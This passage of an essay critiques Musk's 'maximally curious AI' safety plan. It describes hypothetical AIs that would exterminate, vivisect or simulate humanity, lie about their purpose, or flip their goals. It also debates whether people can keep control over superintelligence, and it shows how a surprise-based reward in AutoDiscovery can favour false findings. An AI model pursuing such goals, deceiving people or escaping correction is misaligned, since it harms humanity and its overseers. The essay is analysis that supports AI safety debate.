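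Musk usually argues that people are more interesting than rocks, which few would dispute. But for an AI that maximises what it finds interesting, people would have to be more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Patel suggested that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would add only a tiny number of robots, all identical, and would destroy the information humanity contains.

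He has a point that an AI able to collect the rest of the Sun's light would gain very little by taking Earth's share, which is less than a billionth of the total. But an AI that had not yet left Earth would give up much more by leaving Earth alone. And a maximiser gives even a tiny share to whichever use scores highest.

The rest of the reply is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. It might also keep the information without keeping the people. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations. Most of the simulations would be crude, because crude ones would need less computing power and would answer most of its questions.

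*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same objection in terms of resources, arguing that happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. Musk's argument would be stronger if human minds were so complicated that nothing could substitute for a real society. Nobody knows whether this is true, and he doesn't argue for it.

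### From interest to protection

Even if the AI kept people, it might not treat them well. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually harms the flies. A curious AI might keep people in tanks and poke at them, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Shin was reminded of a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps the last five people alive to torture them.

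The best reply is that interference ruins some observations. A biologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees behave leaves them in the forest, and an AI that wanted to see where humanity was heading would have a similar reason not to steer it. This would protect people from some experiments but not others, because watching is often a poor way to identify causes. Suppose an AI notices that towns with more parks have happier residents. Parks may make people happy, or happy towns may build parks. The AI could find out by bulldozing the parks in half of the towns, chosen at random. A human scientist would refrain because the residents would mind, which is a matter of concern for them rather than curiosity.

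Musk pointed out to Patel that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them. Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for. Musk answered that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. This adds a second goal to curiosity.

In the Isaacson interview, he said (in TMTPost's translation) that a superintelligence would probably not care about people at all and would leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. His 2023 argument also used chimpanzees, but it depended on the AI being curious about people, and an AI that ignored people would not be curious about them. The new comparison is also not very reassuring, because chimpanzees have lost much of their forest to people who were indifferent to them.

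### Once people are understood

Alexander also doubts that the AI's interest would last. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out.

An AI could learn much of what there is to know about people in general from a sample. Suppose it wants to know what share of people would choose a long life over an exciting one, and starts with no idea. If it learns by the counting rule that the agent used for the coin, it gains a total of about 4.4 bits of information from the first thousand people it asks. It would gain about 11.5 more bits from the other eight billion, or roughly a billionth of a bit per person.

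Musk would presumably answer that humanity's future, unlike this share, is not fixed, because people keep inventing things and so there is always something new to learn about them. This is the strongest argument that a curious AI would stay interested in people, and a free civilisation may well never become fully predictable. But it gives the AI a reason to keep people only as long as nothing else changes in more interesting ways.

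One of Musk's own views weakens the case for his proposal. He told Patel that if the world is a simulation, the people running it probably shut down boring simulations, just as people stop spending effort on simulations that have become dull. If curious observers do behave this way, humanity would be safe with a maximally curious AI only while the AI found it entertaining.

### What a machine would find interesting

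So far, "interesting" has had its everyday meaning. But an AI trained on an intrinsic reward would be rewarded according to a formula, and the three best-known formulas give different results.

A machine that sought surprisal or prediction error would prefer noise to people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that written English carries about 1 bit per letter for a good predictor, whereas letters typed at random carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Random typing would therefore score higher than human writing, and Alexander mentions replacing humans with random noise as one way the plan could fail.

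A machine rewarded for information gain would get nothing from the typewriter, and people would be among the richest subjects it could study. But the reward for studying them would shrink as the machine came to understand them, and it would favour whichever experiment taught it most. A patient machine would leave any experiment that might wipe people out until last, as it would the door that might be a trap, but it would not rule the experiment out permanently.

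Compression progress comes closest to fulfilling Schmidhuber's hopes, because human history and culture are full of patterns that a machine has yet to find. But people could hardly supply as much new compressible data as the encryption device, which produces it on demand.

When Musk calls Mars boring, he relies on human taste, and the human dislike of repetition may be a value that other minds lack. Developers could try to train an AI to share that taste, but they would then have to decide what should count as interesting, which is close to the problem of specifying human values that Musk hoped to avoid.

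### Curiosity as honesty

In a transcript of the launch that Readwise published, Musk describes seeking the truth as narrowing the gap between one's beliefs and reality, so he may not mean curiosity as a quantity to maximise.

Taken literally as a goal, maximal curiosity leads back to the dark room problem, because an agent can reduce its prediction errors by simplifying the world instead of learning about it. Alexander imagines an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and which destroys the solar system because empty space leaves nothing to be wrong about. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

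A more charitable reading is that Musk means an AI should believe what the evidence supports and say what it believes. His favourite example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to hide the monolith's nature from them, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk takes the moral to be that nobody should force an AI to lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story instead shows an AI doing what it was told rather than what people wanted.

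This is the most defensible version of the proposal. It gives the AI no score to maximize, so the AI has no incentive to seek out noise or dark rooms. However, it also gives the AI no reason to keep anyone alive. Patel raised the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who could be rigorous about physics while working for those governments. He added that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it was doing. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. But a launch tests only whether the rocket works, and an AI can build a working rocket while lying about its purpose.

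*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that people usually want the truth because it helps them pursue other goals. An AI that sought the truth for this reason would be better at pursuing whatever it wanted, good or bad.

Musk has recently mentioned such goals more directly. In July 2026 he told *The Economist*, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, that developers should try to make sure an AI cares about humanity and wants people to be happy. He still ranked truth-seeking and curiosity as most important for safety, and expected an AI with both to foster humanity. Alexander does not object to curiosity as one goal among several, and calls understanding the universe an admirable aim that "just can't be the whole alignment strategy".

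### Could anyone build it, or take it back?

The first premise may also be false. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI for behaviour that looks curious, and Alexander argues that many different goals would produce the same behaviour. For example, an AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It would explore jungles and icy moons as its trainers hoped, but might later forbid people to have children because new children would complicate matters. Alexander acknowledges that this problem affects any goal developers try to train into an AI, but he suspects that narrowly missing the intended goal is unusually bad when that goal is curiosity, because the possible results include vivisection.

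Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and to stop if it started cutting people up. An AI driven mainly by curiosity would have no reason to obey.

Musk rejects this because he doesn't think people can stay in charge. He told Patel that it would be foolish to expect control over machines with a million times as much intelligence as all living things, so people will have to rely on the AI's values. He also distrusts explicitly programmed morality, partly because someone has to choose whose morality to program. His other worry is that an AI trained to be good might flip to the exact opposite, an idea called the Waluigi effect after a video-game villain. Alexander sees little evidence for the effect, and adds that if it were real, a curious AI could flip too and start preferring moon rocks to people.

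Alexander's plan is clearly safer if Musk is wrong about control, because it lets people correct a mistake. If Musk is right, orders are useless, but that does not show that curiosity is the best value to choose. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Bensinger, who says governments could instead agree to ban the development of superintelligence.

### What language-model agents lack

No existing AI comes close to being maximally curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents are not curious at all. Schmidhuber is among the authors. They would reserve the word for agents that meet these conditions:

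- The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- The predictions improve during the task, because of what the agent observes.
- The agent chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- What it learns remains available after the original observations have dropped out of the text that the model can read at once.
- In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

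Their example is an agent studying a new material. An ordinary agent thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, and revises its hypotheses before choosing the next experiment.

Several methods that researchers call curious fail the first condition. One of them, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, gives a model a bonus for answers that are surprising by its own standards. This bonus is the reverse of the confidence rewards that made models repetitive, but it too depends only on the model's own text. It may produce more varied answers, but the agent cannot learn anything about the world from it. Other agents, such as Voyager, keep a growing library of skills but choose their actions to complete tasks rather than to learn. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist do impressive research,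 but on problems that people set for them.

A language model's predictions improve as it reads more during a task, so one could object that it does learn. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But this kind of learning doesn't make an agent look for informative observations, and the improvement is lost when the text is gone.

They suggest testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, and whether the preference disappears when its designer removes the curiosity reward. They base their own case on the design of existing systems, not on new experiments. The memory condition also seems too strict, since a person with severe amnesia can be curious for an afternoon. An agent could meet all the conditions by studying meaningless pixel patterns, because the conditions require only that it learns,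 not that the knowledge is worth having.

Three systems come close to this proposal. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language and revises them. Rewarding it for prediction error worked best, while rewarding it for learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. SENSEI learns a world model and explores where that model is uncertain, guided by a notion of interestingness fixed in advance. AutoDiscovery is rewarded for surprise about real scientific data.

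### A search for surprising findings

AutoDiscovery comes from *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, by Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues. Given a dataset but no research question, it has a language model propose a hypothesis and test it on the data. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, the system measures the model's belief in the hypothesis before and after the test. The change is the reward the system uses to decide which line of hypotheses to pursue next.

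In a simplified version, the system could ask the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and count the answers. If 20% are "yes" before the test and 90% after it, the relative entropy is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) = 1.65 bits

If the test instead confirms the model's doubts and the share falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is only 0.05 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues report that experts found about two thirds of the discoveries surprising. This is encouraging, because the system calculates surprise from a model's beliefs, and a finding may score as surprising even if every specialist already knows it. Such findings presumably make up much of the remaining third.

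But a surprising finding may also be false, and the reward doesn't distinguish a real discovery from a faulty analysis. Suppose the data use −99 to mark missing ages, and the program reads them as real ages. The false result could move the model from 20% to 90% and earn the full 1.65 bits, about thirty times as much as a correct analysis that confirmed the model's existing belief.

Even rare errors can therefore make up a large share of the discoveries. Suppose the system runs 1,000 tests, and the model's expectation is correct in 950 of them. If 5% of the analyses contain a mistake that reverses the result, about 48 of the correct expectations will seem wrong. About 48 of the 50 wrong expectations will also seem wrong, so half of the surprising findings will be mistakes.

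The model provides some protection because it can reject a result that looks like a bug. Repeating each surprising test with a separately written analysis would help more. If the second analysis also had a 5% chance of error, independent of the first, only about 2 of the false findings would survive, along with 45 of the true ones. Repeating the test would not help if both programs misread the missing ages in the same way. The search would then keep returning to the ages, since hypotheses about them had scored so highly.
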